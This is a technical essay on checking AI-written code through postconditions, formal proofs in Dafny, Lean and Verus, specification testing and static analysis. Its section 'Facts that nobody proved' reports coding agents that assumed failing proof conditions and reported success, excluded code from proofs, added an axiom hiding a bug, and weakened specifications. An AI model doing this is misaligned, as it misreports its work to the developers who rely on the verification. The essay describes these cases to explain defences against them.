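A postcondition covers every input, so one confirmed assertion could replace many approved tests. Endres and colleagues studied how well models write postconditions. They gave the models a function's signature and description and asked for an executable assertion about the return value that does not change the program's state. They requested ten assertions for each function and tested them on EvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with an average of 775 tests per problem. They also had GPT-3.5 write wrong solutions to each problem and counted how many each correct assertion rejected.

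The results show a trade-off between soundness and completeness. When GPT-4 was prompted to describe the function's whole behaviour, 63% of its assertions were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% of the wrong programs on average. When it was prompted to describe only one aspect of the behaviour, 77% were correct, but the correct ones rejected only 52%. Many of the weaker assertions did little more than check a type. In a sample of 900, nearly half included a type check, and type checks rejected only 27% of the wrong programs. An assertion that `remove_duplicates` returns a list would be correct on either reading, so the developer couldn't use it to find out which one the agent had chosen.

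Endres and colleagues then used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, and took the descriptions from comments in the source code. An assertion caught a bug if it passed all the tests on the repaired program and failed at least one on the buggy program. Together, the assertions from two models and two prompts caught 64 of 525 bugs (12%). The best single combination of model and prompt, GPT-4 with the buggy code in the prompt, caught 47 (9%).

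In one of these bugs, a function that wraps text produced lines that were too long. Its comment gave the number of characters to display per line, and GPT-4 turned this into an assertion that no line exceeds that width. The assertion caught the bug and showed what was wrong. TOGA, an older neural tool that predicts the expected outcome of automatically generated tests, caught 42 of the 525 bugs. Only five of these were among the 64, so the two methods complement each other. On the 101 bugs that at least one of the two had caught, Daikon found three assertions that distinguished the buggy program from the repaired one, and two of these did not hold in general.

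These figures do not show that a developer could have caught one bug in eight, because the researchers used the repaired program to separate correct assertions from wrong ones. A developer with a new bug has no repaired program. Even in the best combination, only 39% of GPT-4's individual assertions compiled and passed the tests on the repaired program. The developer would have had to reject the other 61% herself or find another way to filter them.

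*ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of statements the developer has to confirm by generating class invariants. A class invariant is a property that holds before and after every public operation on an object. For example, in a doubly linked list, the next element's back link must always point to the current element. GPT-4o writes the invariants together with sequences of operations that exercise the class, and the tool discards any invariant that fails during those operations. On nine C++ data structures, this filter raised the share of invariants that passed the unit tests from 77% to 100%.

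The tool also generated invariants for a class of about 1,600 lines in Z3, a widely used automated theorem prover. One of Z3's main authors reviewed 56 invariants and found 11 distinct ones that were correct and useful, including two that the developers had already written. Two were wrong, and most of the others were trivial or repeated. He still had to read about five invariants for each useful one. The filter also assumes that the existing code is correct, so it would discard a true invariant that a bug violates. It is therefore safer to generate invariants before an agent's patch and check the patch against them than to generate them from the patch itself.

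### Testing the specification

A tool can discard some bad specifications before the developer reads any. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) measures the soundness and completeness of a postcondition φ using only a test suite, before any implementation exists. For an input i and an output o, Lahiri's tool checks the Hoare triple {true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}. For soundness, the triple should hold for every correct output. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs for which the triple fails.

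Python can evaluate an assertion directly, but it cannot run a Dafny postcondition about all integers. Lahiri's tool therefore replaces the function body with a fixed output and uses the Dafny verifier to check whether the postcondition holds.

His main example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the common elements of two arrays, a and b. With the variables renamed, it reads:

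```dafny
ensures forall n :: n in output ==> (InArray(a, n) && InArray(b, n))
ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |output| ==> output[p] != output[q]
```

The first line requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and the second forbids repeats. The researchers who built the dataset had labelled this specification strong, but it doesn't require the result to contain all the common elements. An empty list satisfies both lines, so a function that always returned one could pass the verifier.

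For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the right output is [4,5]. The specification accepts it, and accepts the right outputs of the other tests too, so it is sound with respect to the suite. To measure completeness, Lahiri's tool alters a list by dropping an element or inserting a random number. Here is one possible set of five altered outputs:

| Altered output | Original specification | With `<==>` in the first line |
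|---|---|---|
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [5] | accepts | rejects |
| [4,9,5] | rejects | rejects |
| [4,5,7] | rejects | rejects |
| [4,4,5] | rejects | rejects |
| Completeness | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1 |

Lahiri reports the same score of 0.6 for the original. The repair changes the first `==>`, which means "implies", to `<==>`. Every common element must then occur in the result, so [4], [5] and the empty list all fail. The second line is still needed, because [4,4,5] satisfies the repaired first line.

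Lahiri applied the tool to 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, those the researchers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below. He found at least two more "strong" specifications that were too weak. One was for a function that returns the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it accepted any result at least that large. The soundness check found a problem with GPT-4's specification for removing duplicates, which kept one copy of each repeated number although the tests required removing every copy. It also revealed mistakes in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

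Both scores depend on somebody having already supplied the right outputs. If an agent writes both the tests and the postcondition, it can misread the request in both and still get a perfect score. Tests that the developer approved in TiCoder would be a better basis, although a few examples cannot show that a postcondition is sound on every input. The altered outputs also need to resemble real mistakes. *MutDafny* (2025) plants small faults in the program instead of changing its outputs. If the verifier accepts a program whose behaviour has changed, the specification is too weak to exclude that fault.

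### Specification-driven tools

Developers can already use tools that write a specification before the code. GitHub's Spec Kit organises an agent's work around written requirements. Lahiri says such tools make it easier to trace code back to a requirement, but objects that the requirements remain informal and no machine can check them.

Kiro, a coding environment from Amazon Web Services, derives checks from written requirements. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, the developer's first prompt leads to requirements, then a design, a list of tasks and finally code. The agent writes the requirements using sentence templates called EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), and the developer can revise the requirements before any code exists. For a site that sells cars, one requirement might be that the system shall allow authenticated users to view active listings. Kiro restates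 this as the property that any authenticated user can view any active listing, then generates many users and listings and tests the property on them.

If a generated input violates a property, Kiro can change the code itself or offer to correct the specification, the code or the test. The developer then has a concrete case to judge, as in TiCoder, but only after the agent has written the code. Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes such a case in a service that stored API keys, which are credentials for other software. The test saved a key and checked that it could retrieve the same key. It failed on the 75th generated input because the code mishandled JavaScript's prototypes, the objects from which other objects inherit properties. This is the vendor's account of a single bug, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

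Most requests change an existing program, and Lahiri lists the intent behind a change as an open problem because that intent includes everything that should stay the same. Kiro has a separate kind of specification for bug fixes. Kiro's *New spec types* describes three groups of property-based tests, which check that the bug exists, that the patch fixes it and that other behaviour has not changed. The third group helps because a patch can pass a single test that reproduces the bug and still break something else.

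Kiro's documentation acknowledges that a property can be too weak or wrong, in which case code that behaves wrongly will pass. The risk arises when the agent turns a sentence into a property. If the developer approves "the system shall remove duplicates from the list", the agent still has to choose between two properties, and her approval does not settle which is right. To settle that, she would have to read the property too, or see what it requires for [1,2,3,2,4].

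### The price of a question

TiCoder needs many candidate programs to find disagreements. With 100 programs and 50 tests, it may need 5,000 test runs to clarify a function of a few lines. A patch to a large project costs far more to generate. At SpecRover's 2024 average of $0.65 per issue, 100 independent patches would cost $65, and each test might require building the whole project. Lahiri concedes that sampling becomes expensive for large blocks of code and for tasks that span several functions, and he calls for ways to choose questions without sampling.

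A smaller sample would often be enough. If a model chooses one reading 60% of the time and another 40%, the probability that ten independent programs all follow the same reading is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But if only one program in ten matches what the developer wants, a sample of ten will miss that reading 35% of the time.

Sampling specifications may also take less computation than sampling programs, since a postcondition is often one line. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) offers some evidence that comparing sampled specifications would reveal disagreements. In that study, GPT-4.1-mini processed the eligibility criteria of clinical trials twice, once with instructions to stay literal and once with instructions to interpret the clinical intent. A verifier found that the resulting conditions agreed in 54 of 91 usable documents (59.3%). Some of the disagreement must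 come from the different instructions, and medical criteria are not code. Still, a tool that asked about every disagreement would have asked about four in ten of these documents.

A second objection is that questions interrupt people. A developer who delegates a task to an agent usually wants to do something else in the meantime, and she may return to find it waiting for an answer. The best reply is that a few questions usually suffice. In 2022 experiments with OpenAI's Codex model, Lahiri and colleagues obtained a test that matched the simulated user's intent for 87% of MBPP problems after an average of 1.7 questions, and for 96% of HumanEval problems after an average of 1.5. In a small study with 15 developers, Fakhoury and colleagues found that answering the questions did not significantly lengthen the task.

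A real developer can also answer wrongly, and TiCoder then discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that she can skip a question. The timing of the question also matters. Kiro has her review the requirements before the agent starts, when corrections take the least work, but she may not yet know which details will matter. An agent could instead choose an interpretation, finish the patch and put the question in the pull request: "For [1,2,3,2,4] this returns [1,2,3,4]. Is that what you want?" She could answer when she reviews the code, and if the agent had guessed wrong, it would have to try again.

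## Proving the code and reviewing only the specification

After the developer tells the agent that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4], she still has to find out whether the code is correct for every other list. She could read the code or run more tests. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann would rather have the agent prove that its code meets the specification and let a small program check the proof. The model may well produce nonsense, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again, so nobody needs to trust it. If this works, he writes, "we wouldn't even need to bother looking at the AI-generated code any more", just as programmers don't read the machine code that a compiler produces.

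Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* uses the term vericoding for having a person write the formal specification and an AI write both the code and the proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, argues that a model can overfit to any fixed way of testing. "A proof cannot be gamed," he writes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He also expects proofs to help against sabotage, such as poisoned training data, because a specification defines correct behaviour independently of the model that wrote the code.

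Until recently, the objection to proving code correct was its cost. According to Kleppmann, the seL4 operating-system kernel had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof. Kleppmann expects language models to make proofs cost less than the bugs, but he concedes that the difficulty then lies in the specification, because the developer has to know whether the proved properties are the ones she cares about.

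### Proof-carrying code

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the separation between an untrusted producer and a small checker to George Necula's 1997 work on proof-carrying code. Necula wanted a computer to run a stranger's program safely. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may access only its own region of memory. The producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program's instructions what must be proved, then checks that the proof does so. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is mechanical. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

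Necula's scheme does not depend on who produces the code and proof, so a language model can produce them. But the receiver wrote the policy, and one policy served for many programs. A coding agent often writes the specification along with the code and the proof, and every task needs a new specification. Most of the problems with Kleppmann's proposal come from these differences.

### A proof of `remove_duplicates`

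Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, the version of the function that drops every repeated number could look like this:

```dafny
method RemoveDuplicates(numbers: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  requires |numbers| <= 10000
  ensures forall n :: n in output <==> multiset(numbers)[n] == 1
{
  output := [];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |numbers|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |numbers|
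    invariant forall n :: n in output <==>
              (n in numbers[..i] && multiset(numbers)[n] == 1)
  {
    if multiset(numbers)[numbers[i]] == 1 {
      output := output + [numbers[i]];
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition. The proof doesn't need it, but suppose the developer wants to limit the list's length because the method recounts the whole list for each element and is slow on long lists. Any Dafny code that calls the method must then prove that the list it passes is short enough. The `ensures` line is the postcondition from Lahiri's scale of specifications, and `multiset(numbers)[n]` is the number of times n occurs in the input.

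The two `invariant` lines are loop invariants, statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. A verifier needs them because it cannot try every possible number of passes. The second requires the output to contain exactly the elements among the first i that occur once in the whole list. For [1,2,3,2,4], after three passes, i is 3 and the output is [1,3]. The 2 is missing because another 2 comes later.

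Dafny turns the method into logical conditions. Write Inv(i, output) for the two invariants together and Post(output) for the postcondition. The main conditions are:

```
Start:  |numbers| <= 10000                     ==>  Inv(0, [])
Pass:   Inv(i, output)  &&  i < |numbers|      ==>  Inv(i + 1, output')
End:    Inv(i, output)  &&  i >= |numbers|     ==>  Post(output)
```

Here output′ is the output after one pass, with numbers[i] appended if it occurs once and unchanged otherwise. Other conditions require that the method never reads outside the list and that the loop terminates. Dafny passes the conditions to Z3, which searches for values that make any of them false. If Z3 shows that no such values exist, the conditions hold for every permitted list.

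Suppose the agent had misread the request and replaced the test in the `if` line with `numbers[i] !in output`, which keeps one copy of each number. The condition for a pass is then false, because on the list [2,2] the first pass puts a 2 into the output although 2 occurs twice. Dafny reports that it could not prove that the loop maintains the second invariant.

Correct code can also fail verification. If the agent restores the original test but deletes the second invariant, Dafny has no information about the output when the loop ends and reports that it could not prove the postcondition. After a failed check, the agent therefore has to find out what is missing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), by an engineer at a German security company, describes an agent that sorts each failure into one of five causes: a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant, a missing statement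 about what the code leaves unchanged, or a limitation of the prover.

The developer can ignore all of this and read only the `requires` and `ensures` lines, but she has to read them closely because they still permit [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4].

### Solvers and kernels

Verus, a verifier for Rust, and F\*, a research language from Microsoft and others, also pass most of their conditions to a solver such as Z3. This saves a lot of work, but the developer has to trust the solver, a large and complicated program, when it reports that a condition holds.

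Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) instead keep a complete proof, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that the kernel can be small because it only applies the rules of logic, while the hard search for the proof happens elsewhere. De Moura puts the size of a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines. Other people can write their own kernels to recheck the same proofs. The Lean project's slides (Lean, 2026) list kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and point out that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would catch alone.

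De Moura also argues that solvers are a poor fit for AI because they return only pass or fail, which gives a model nothing to learn from. He has a stake in the comparison, and recent results don't support his claim. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 Rust problems with the longest reference proofs in their benchmark, and it found proofs that Verus accepted for 49 of them. They caution that the model may have seen the reference proofs, which had been public for months. The better argument for a kernel is that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, while relying on a Verus verdict requires trusting Verus.

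### How often models find the proofs

Benchmarks of verified code differ mainly in how much the model has to write, as a comparison in *P3* (2026) shows. In Verina and CLEVER, both for Lean, the model writes the specification, the code and the proof. The vericoding benchmark, with 12,504 specifications for Dafny, Verus and Lean, supplies the specification, and the model writes the code and the proof. DafnyBench also supplies the code, so the model writes only the hints that Dafny needs, such as loop invariants.

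*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate on DafnyBench rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the strongest single model in a later test. About 96% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models.

*VeriContest* (2026), a set of competitive-programming problems in Rust with specifications for Verus, scores the steps separately. GPT-5.5 had the best results in May 2026, with one attempt at each problem.

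| What GPT-5.5 had to write | What it was given | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Description | 92.18% |
| Specification | Description | 48.31% |
| Proof | Specification and code | 13.95% |
| All three | Description | 5.29% |

Proving the code soon stopped looking like the obstacle. By October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, a company that builds a Rust verifier, had translated the specifications and code of all 1,007 problems into 1,325 Lean theorems. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. A second run, which used the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first and Opus only where Luna failed, also proved every theorem, for a recorded $643.

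The two sets of figures measure different things because GPT-5.5 had a single attempt, while the Opus agents could run Lean without limit and submit up to 40 times. Even so, 71% of the Opus agents' proofs passed at the first official check. Repeated attempts are fair here because the checker rejects bad proofs, and an agent could also retry in practical use. Asymptotic tested its own product, but whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who ran the test.

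However, each problem came with a specification and code that had already passed review. Writing an adequate specification is now the weaker step in the table, and no proof checker can give feedback on whether the specification matches the description. The problems are also small and self-contained. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks consist almost entirely of sequential programs and leave out concurrency and shared, changeable memory, which make real systems hard to verify.

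### Larger verified programs

VeriStruct is one of two intermediate steps that Lahiri reports between verifying benchmark functions and verifying whole systems. It works on complete data-structure modules in Verus, such as linked lists, hash maps and B-trees, and verified nearly all the functions in 11 such modules. A module is harder to verify than a single function because its functions share data and must all maintain the same invariants on it.

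3DGen produces parsers that check whether incoming network packets are well formed. Agents read an internet standard and write a description of the packet format in a small language called 3D. A separate tool generates C code from that description, together with a proof in F\* that the code is memory-safe and accepts exactly the packets described. The project covered 20 formats. The models write only the description, so that is the only place they can introduce a mistake. If an agent misreads the length of a field, the parser will enforce the wrong length and the proof will still hold.

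In 2026, agents wrote much larger proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had Claude Code write most of a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel developed at MIT. Xv6 runs on several processor cores, so the proof had to handle the concurrency that the benchmarks omit. Philipp's agents wrote and verified cryptographic code, network protocols and a chat client in SPARK, a form of Ada used for high-integrity software. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, directed agents that built a verified compiler and a small multitasking system, and he read none of the proofs. In de Moura's *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), ten agents built a small verified programming language with no human edits.

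| Project | Size | What the proofs cover | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | 6,657 lines of existing C and assembly, about 1.6 million lines of proof | Kernel safety and the console output of a few programs | 102 days |
| Security software (Philipp) | 77,700 lines of SPARK and Ada | Mostly the absence of run-time errors | 16 hours of supervision and €150 for three modules |
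| Compiler and multitasking system (Hickey) | About 16,000 lines of Lean | Correct compilation of control constructs, among other properties | Part of a five-week project on consumer subscriptions |
| Small language (de Moura) | About 7,400 lines of Lean | Type safety, memory safety and five optimisations | One weekend |

The effort was tiny compared with seL4's. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and verify a comparable version of one of Philipp's modules, the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, while the agent needed about six hours of Philipp's supervision. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. Experts also led all four projects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper, and several times they had to discard days of an agent's work because they had not yet understood the problem well enough to state it.

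### Proofs that establish too little

A verifier proves only what the specification requires. If the agent deletes the `ensures` line from `RemoveDuplicates`, Dafny accepts any body that terminates and never indexes outside the list, including one that always returns an empty list.

In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues found almost exactly this in a published method for generating Python through Dafny. They repeated the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The example in the method's prompt had none either, and instead listed expected outputs in statements that Dafny assumes are true during the proof and tests only when the program runs. Most of the programs were good, and 92.6% of all samples passed HumanEval's tests, but developers could learn very little about a program from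 the fact that it was "verified".

The paper's headline figure, which is more striking but less fair, is that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. As Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, a complete postcondition written directly into the method, like the one in `RemoveDuplicates`, would fail this test.

Their own system, VCG, requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, but this did not solve the problem. For the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, VCG produced 1,545 fully verified Rust programs, and 229 of them (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves. The other 1,316 programs passed, but only 535 of them (40.7%) had specifications that met the benchmark's checks, which include whether a specification accepts right outputs and rejects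 wrong ones. In the remaining 781 cases, a developer who followed Kleppmann's advice would have read an inadequate specification and skipped code that passed its tests.

Experts can also miss a vacuous theorem. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to archive the documents of all finished subprojects, and the agent answered that one was unfinished. The theorem about surviving a crash was vacuous because it assumed that every reboot began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this in a design document, as part of a long list of details that neither researcher had read in full.

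### Facts that nobody proved

Verifiers let users assume a fact without proof, which has legitimate uses, such as describing a library that the verifier cannot analyse. But an assumption can also make a proof meaningless. If the agent puts the statement `assume false` at the top of `RemoveDuplicates`, every later condition can be proved, because anything follows from a falsehood.

Agents do use this escape. When Philipp's agent could not prove parts of an encryption scheme called ML-KEM, it assumed the failing conditions held and reported success. After he banned this practice in the agent's instructions, the agent began to exclude pieces of code from the proof. In the xv6 project, an agent trying to verify a function for allocating files changed the kernel's code and added an axiom. The axiom hid a bug in the function that the agent had not noticed.

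Lean provides a good mechanical defence because it can list every axiom on which a theorem depends. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if the list contained nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The theorem also had to match the original byte for byte, so that the agent could not make it easier. A fresh copy of the project then had to pass the same check. Kaashoek and Zeldovich put each function's specification in a separate file from its proof, because agents had been weakening specifications to make proofs go through. SPARK is harder to police because code that handles network connections has to stay outside the proof. Philipp still relies on instructions and human review there.

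With such controls, de Moura's claim that a proof cannot be gamed seems right. The agents in these cases never got a false step past a checker. They changed the statement being proved or added assumptions, and a project can prevent this by not letting the agent edit the statement or the list of permitted assumptions.

### What lies outside the proof

A proof is about a model of the program, but the program itself runs on real software and hardware. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib, which revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proof was correct but did not cover the runtime, so the verified program could still crash.

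Philipp lists similar gaps in his own work. An unverified compiler turns his verified source code into machine code. The proofs also can't show that encryption takes the same time for every secret key, so he tests that with separate tools. If the time varied with the key, an attacker who measured it could learn something about the key. De Moura believes proofs can cover timing as well, but only with specialised languages that describe the program at that level.

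Verified code can also fail in a more ordinary way, by being too slow. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that agents produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty. After translation into Python, only six passed the usual tests, while 44 exceeded the time limit and two ran out of memory. The translation probably accounts for some of the slowness, but the verification did not cover speed, so a slow algorithm could pass it, as can the repeated counting in `RemoveDuplicates`.

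One reply is to include more of the environment in the proof. zkSecurity, a security firm, describes on its blog how to verify the C source and then compile it with CompCert, a C compiler that has its own correctness proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich instead proved their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, using an official model of the RISC-V processor, so they have to trust that model but not a compiler. They found a bug in the model while working on the proof. Each extension covers more of the real machine, but some part always remains outside the proof.

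### Checking the specification itself

Automated checks can test the specification before the developer reviews it. Clover, which Chuyue Sun and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares a function's code, its English documentation and its formal annotations (preconditions and postconditions). Dafny checks whether the code meets the annotations. For the other comparisons, a language model reconstructs one of the three from another, and Clover tests whether the reconstruction agrees with the original.

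Suppose the annotation for `RemoveDuplicates` required only that every element of the output occur once in the input. A model that sees only that annotation might write a function that returns an empty list. Its outputs would differ from the original code's, showing that the annotation is too weak. Or suppose the documentation reads "Remove duplicates from the list". A model that sees only this sentence might write a postcondition that requires the output to keep one copy of each number. This would contradict the original annotation, so Clover would reject the combination, revealing the ambiguity.

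Like TiCoder, Clover will probably miss a misreading that the model makes every time, because its checks measure consistency. Consistency is useful evidence against careless mistakes, but only weak evidence that the code does what the user intended.

Hickey tries to make the specification easier for a reader to review. His agents deliver each proof with a certificate, a simpler statement that follows from the full specification, and Lean checks that it does follow. For `RemoveDuplicates`, one certificate could state that the output for [1,2,3,2,4] contains 1, 3 and 4 but not 2. A developer who reads it learns something true about the code without understanding the quantifiers. But a certificate may be weaker than the specification, so she could approve several and still overlook a requirement that is missing from both the certificates and the specification. Hickey also has an agent interview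 him about his requirements before any code exists. He concludes that a kernel cannot check the step where a person says what is wanted or the later step where a person reads what the agents have proved.

De Moura suggests a shortcut that avoids almost all formal notation. The developer and the AI write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast program and proves that the two always give the same result. The slow program is the specification, and any programmer can read it.

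### Code that suits this approach

The case for reviewing only the specification is strongest where many people have already agreed on what the code should do. Memory errors are again the easy example, because proving that code has no run-time errors requires hardly any specification, and most of Philipp's 77,700 lines have been proved to this level. Such a proof rules out a large class of security holes, but it does not show that a function returns the right answer. Philipp's SSH software, for example, combined two values in the wrong order when it derived its encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and the error became apparent only when the software failed to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation.

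Cryptographic algorithms, file formats, compilers and data structures suit the approach too, because a standard or a short mathematical statement says what they should do. De Moura's main example is a version of zlib that an AI agent rewrote in Lean. The agent proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input smaller than a gibibyte. This statement fits in three lines and replaces a lot of reading. But a compressor and decompressor that both left their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The developer therefore also needs evidence that the output is smaller and follows the zlib format, and the library's existing tests provided some for this version.

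The approach saves no reading for a function as small as `remove_duplicates`, because the body of the model's Python version and the Dafny postcondition are each one line long. The developer would read a line in a notation she may not know instead of one in a language she uses every day, and it is uncertain whether people notice mistakes in such notation. The approach saves more reading as the code gets longer relative to its specification.

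Some software has no formal statement of what counts as correct. Philipp observes that no proof condition expresses whether his chat client's graphical interface feels smooth or looks acceptable. Business rules are often just as hard to settle, because people who request a feature discover what they want when they see it working. De Moura adds that the specification of a medical device or a voting system contains decisions about values. People still have to make those decisions, though writing the specification formally makes them public.

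Few existing programs have a formal specification, but where one exists, a proof can make a patch much easier to review. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the xv6 source, the compiled kernel changed and many proofs broke, and an agent repaired them within several hours. If a patch with repaired proofs leaves the specification unchanged, the reviewer knows that every proved property still holds and has no new specification to read. If the patch changes the specification, the reviewer can start with those lines. The researchers found that specification changes took their agents the longest, because strengthening the specification of one function can force changes in many others.

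## Analysing the change with independent tools and models

Without a formal specification, a reviewer cannot ask for a proof that a patch is right, but she can still find out what it does without relying on the agent that wrote it, whose explanation may repeat its mistake. GitLab warns that a review agent that shares the coding agent's assumptions tends to find the same things plausible and overlook the same edge cases. GitLab recommends using a different model for the review, or at least a new session with no access to the coding agent's reasoning.

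A static analyser applies the same fixed rules to every patch, whoever wrote it. A model can take far more into account, including what the request probably meant, but its verdict on the same patch may change between runs. GitLab advises running the fixed rules first, as close as possible to when the code is written, so that models and people can concentrate on problems that need reasoning.

### Following untrusted input through a patch

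Suppose the developer keeps her lists in a database, and an agent's patch lets visitors to a website look up a list by name:

```python
def show_list(request):
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT number FROM items WHERE list_name = '" + name + "'"
    rows = db.execute(query)
    return remove_duplicates([row[0] for row in rows])
```

Taint analysis, a kind of static analysis, follows data from untrusted sources to places where it could do harm. Here `request.args` is a source, because a visitor can type anything into a web address, and `db.execute` is a dangerous destination, because it runs commands on the database. The analysis goes through the function and keeps a set of variables that may hold untrusted data:

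| Step | Variables that may hold untrusted data |
|---|---|
| `name` receives the visitor's text | name |
| `query` includes `name` | name, query |
| `db.execute` receives `query` | Alarm |

This alarm is true. If a visitor enters `x' OR 'a'='a` as the name, the condition becomes `list_name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`, which holds for every row, so the visitor receives numbers from everybody's lists. The usual fix is to send the name to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats it as code.

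Now suppose another patch lets visitors choose how to sort the names of the lists:

```python
def show_names(request):
    column = request.args["sort"]
    if column not in ("name", "created"):
        return "Unknown column"
    return db.execute("SELECT name FROM lists ORDER BY " + column)
```

A simple taint analysis does not interpret the condition in the `if` line, so it keeps `column` in the set and raises the same alarm. This time the alarm is false, because only two harmless words can pass the check. A more precise analysis would recognise this check but might miss a more complicated one.

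Where two branches of a program meet, the analysis takes the union of their sets. It analyses each loop repeatedly until the set stops growing, which must happen because the program has a finite number of variables. This is a simple case of abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. An analysis can approximate a program's behaviour in two ways. A "may" analysis covers every possible behaviour and some impossible ones, so it doesn't miss errors but can raise false alarms. A "must" analysis reports only behaviour that can really occur, so the errors it reports are real but it can miss others.

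Static analysers look for things that would be faults in almost any program, such as injected commands, the use of a missing value or a file that is never closed. SonarQube matches suspicious patterns in the code and its data flow, while Infer tracks missing values and open resources across functions. When He and colleagues ran both on Java projects, the tools flagged largely different places, even for the same kinds of fault. A clean report from one tool is therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent.

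Neither version of `remove_duplicates` would trigger such a warning, because both are safe, ordinary Python. The analyser has no information about which list the developer wanted. It can miss security holes for the same reason. After the repair, `show_list` still displays any list to anybody who knows its name. If the lists are private, that is a serious fault, but nothing in the code marks them as private.

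### Comparing the old and new versions

The code that a patch replaces is a useful reference for checking the patch. A tool can run both versions on the same generated inputs, without anyone supplying the correct outputs, and any difference in the results is something the patch changed.

Suppose the project already has a version of `remove_duplicates` that drops every repeated number, and a user complains that it is slow on long lists. The agent replaces its body:

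```python
return [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]   # old
return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))                    # new
```

| Input | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| [] | [] | [] |
| [3,1,2] | [3,1,2] | [3,1,2] |
| [1,2,3,2,4] | [1,3,4] | [1,2,3,4] |
| [5,5] | [] | [5] |

If the pull request is titled "Speed up `remove_duplicates`", the differences on the last two inputs are almost certainly mistakes, since a faster function should return the same lists. If the title is "Keep one copy of each repeated number", the same differences are the purpose of the patch. A tool can find the differences automatically, but separating mistakes from intended changes requires some knowledge of the intent. The comparison also misses any bug that both versions share, and it can't be used on a new function because there is no earlier version to compare against.

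*Testora* (2025) automates both steps. The tool generates tests for the code that a pull request changes and runs them on both versions. A model then uses the text of the pull request to classify each difference as intended or unintended. The tool found 19 real problems in open-source projects. On average, checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes of computing time and cost $0.003. The developers of SciPy, a scientific library for Python, asked for the tool to check more of their pull requests.

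*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Meta uses on its own systems. Most generated tests are hardening tests, which pass when a tool writes them and protect the code against later mistakes. Meta wanted catching tests, which pass on the old code and fail on the proposed change. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) had already set out this distinction. Such a failure shows only that behaviour changed, so Becker and colleagues treat it as a possible bug until someone confirms it.

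They compared two ways of writing catching tests. One, called "dodgy diff", treats the patch as if it were a bug and has a model write tests that distinguish it from the old code. In the other, a model infers the intent of the patch from its code, title and summary, and lists ways an attempt to implement it could go wrong. It plants each mistake in the old code, writes tests that detect them, and runs the tests on the real patch. For the faster `remove_duplicates`, one risk is that the new version treats repeated numbers differently. A test that expects [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4] would detect the planted mistake and then fail on the agent's patch.

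| Method | Tests | Candidates | Share of changes with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening tests with no further requirement | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
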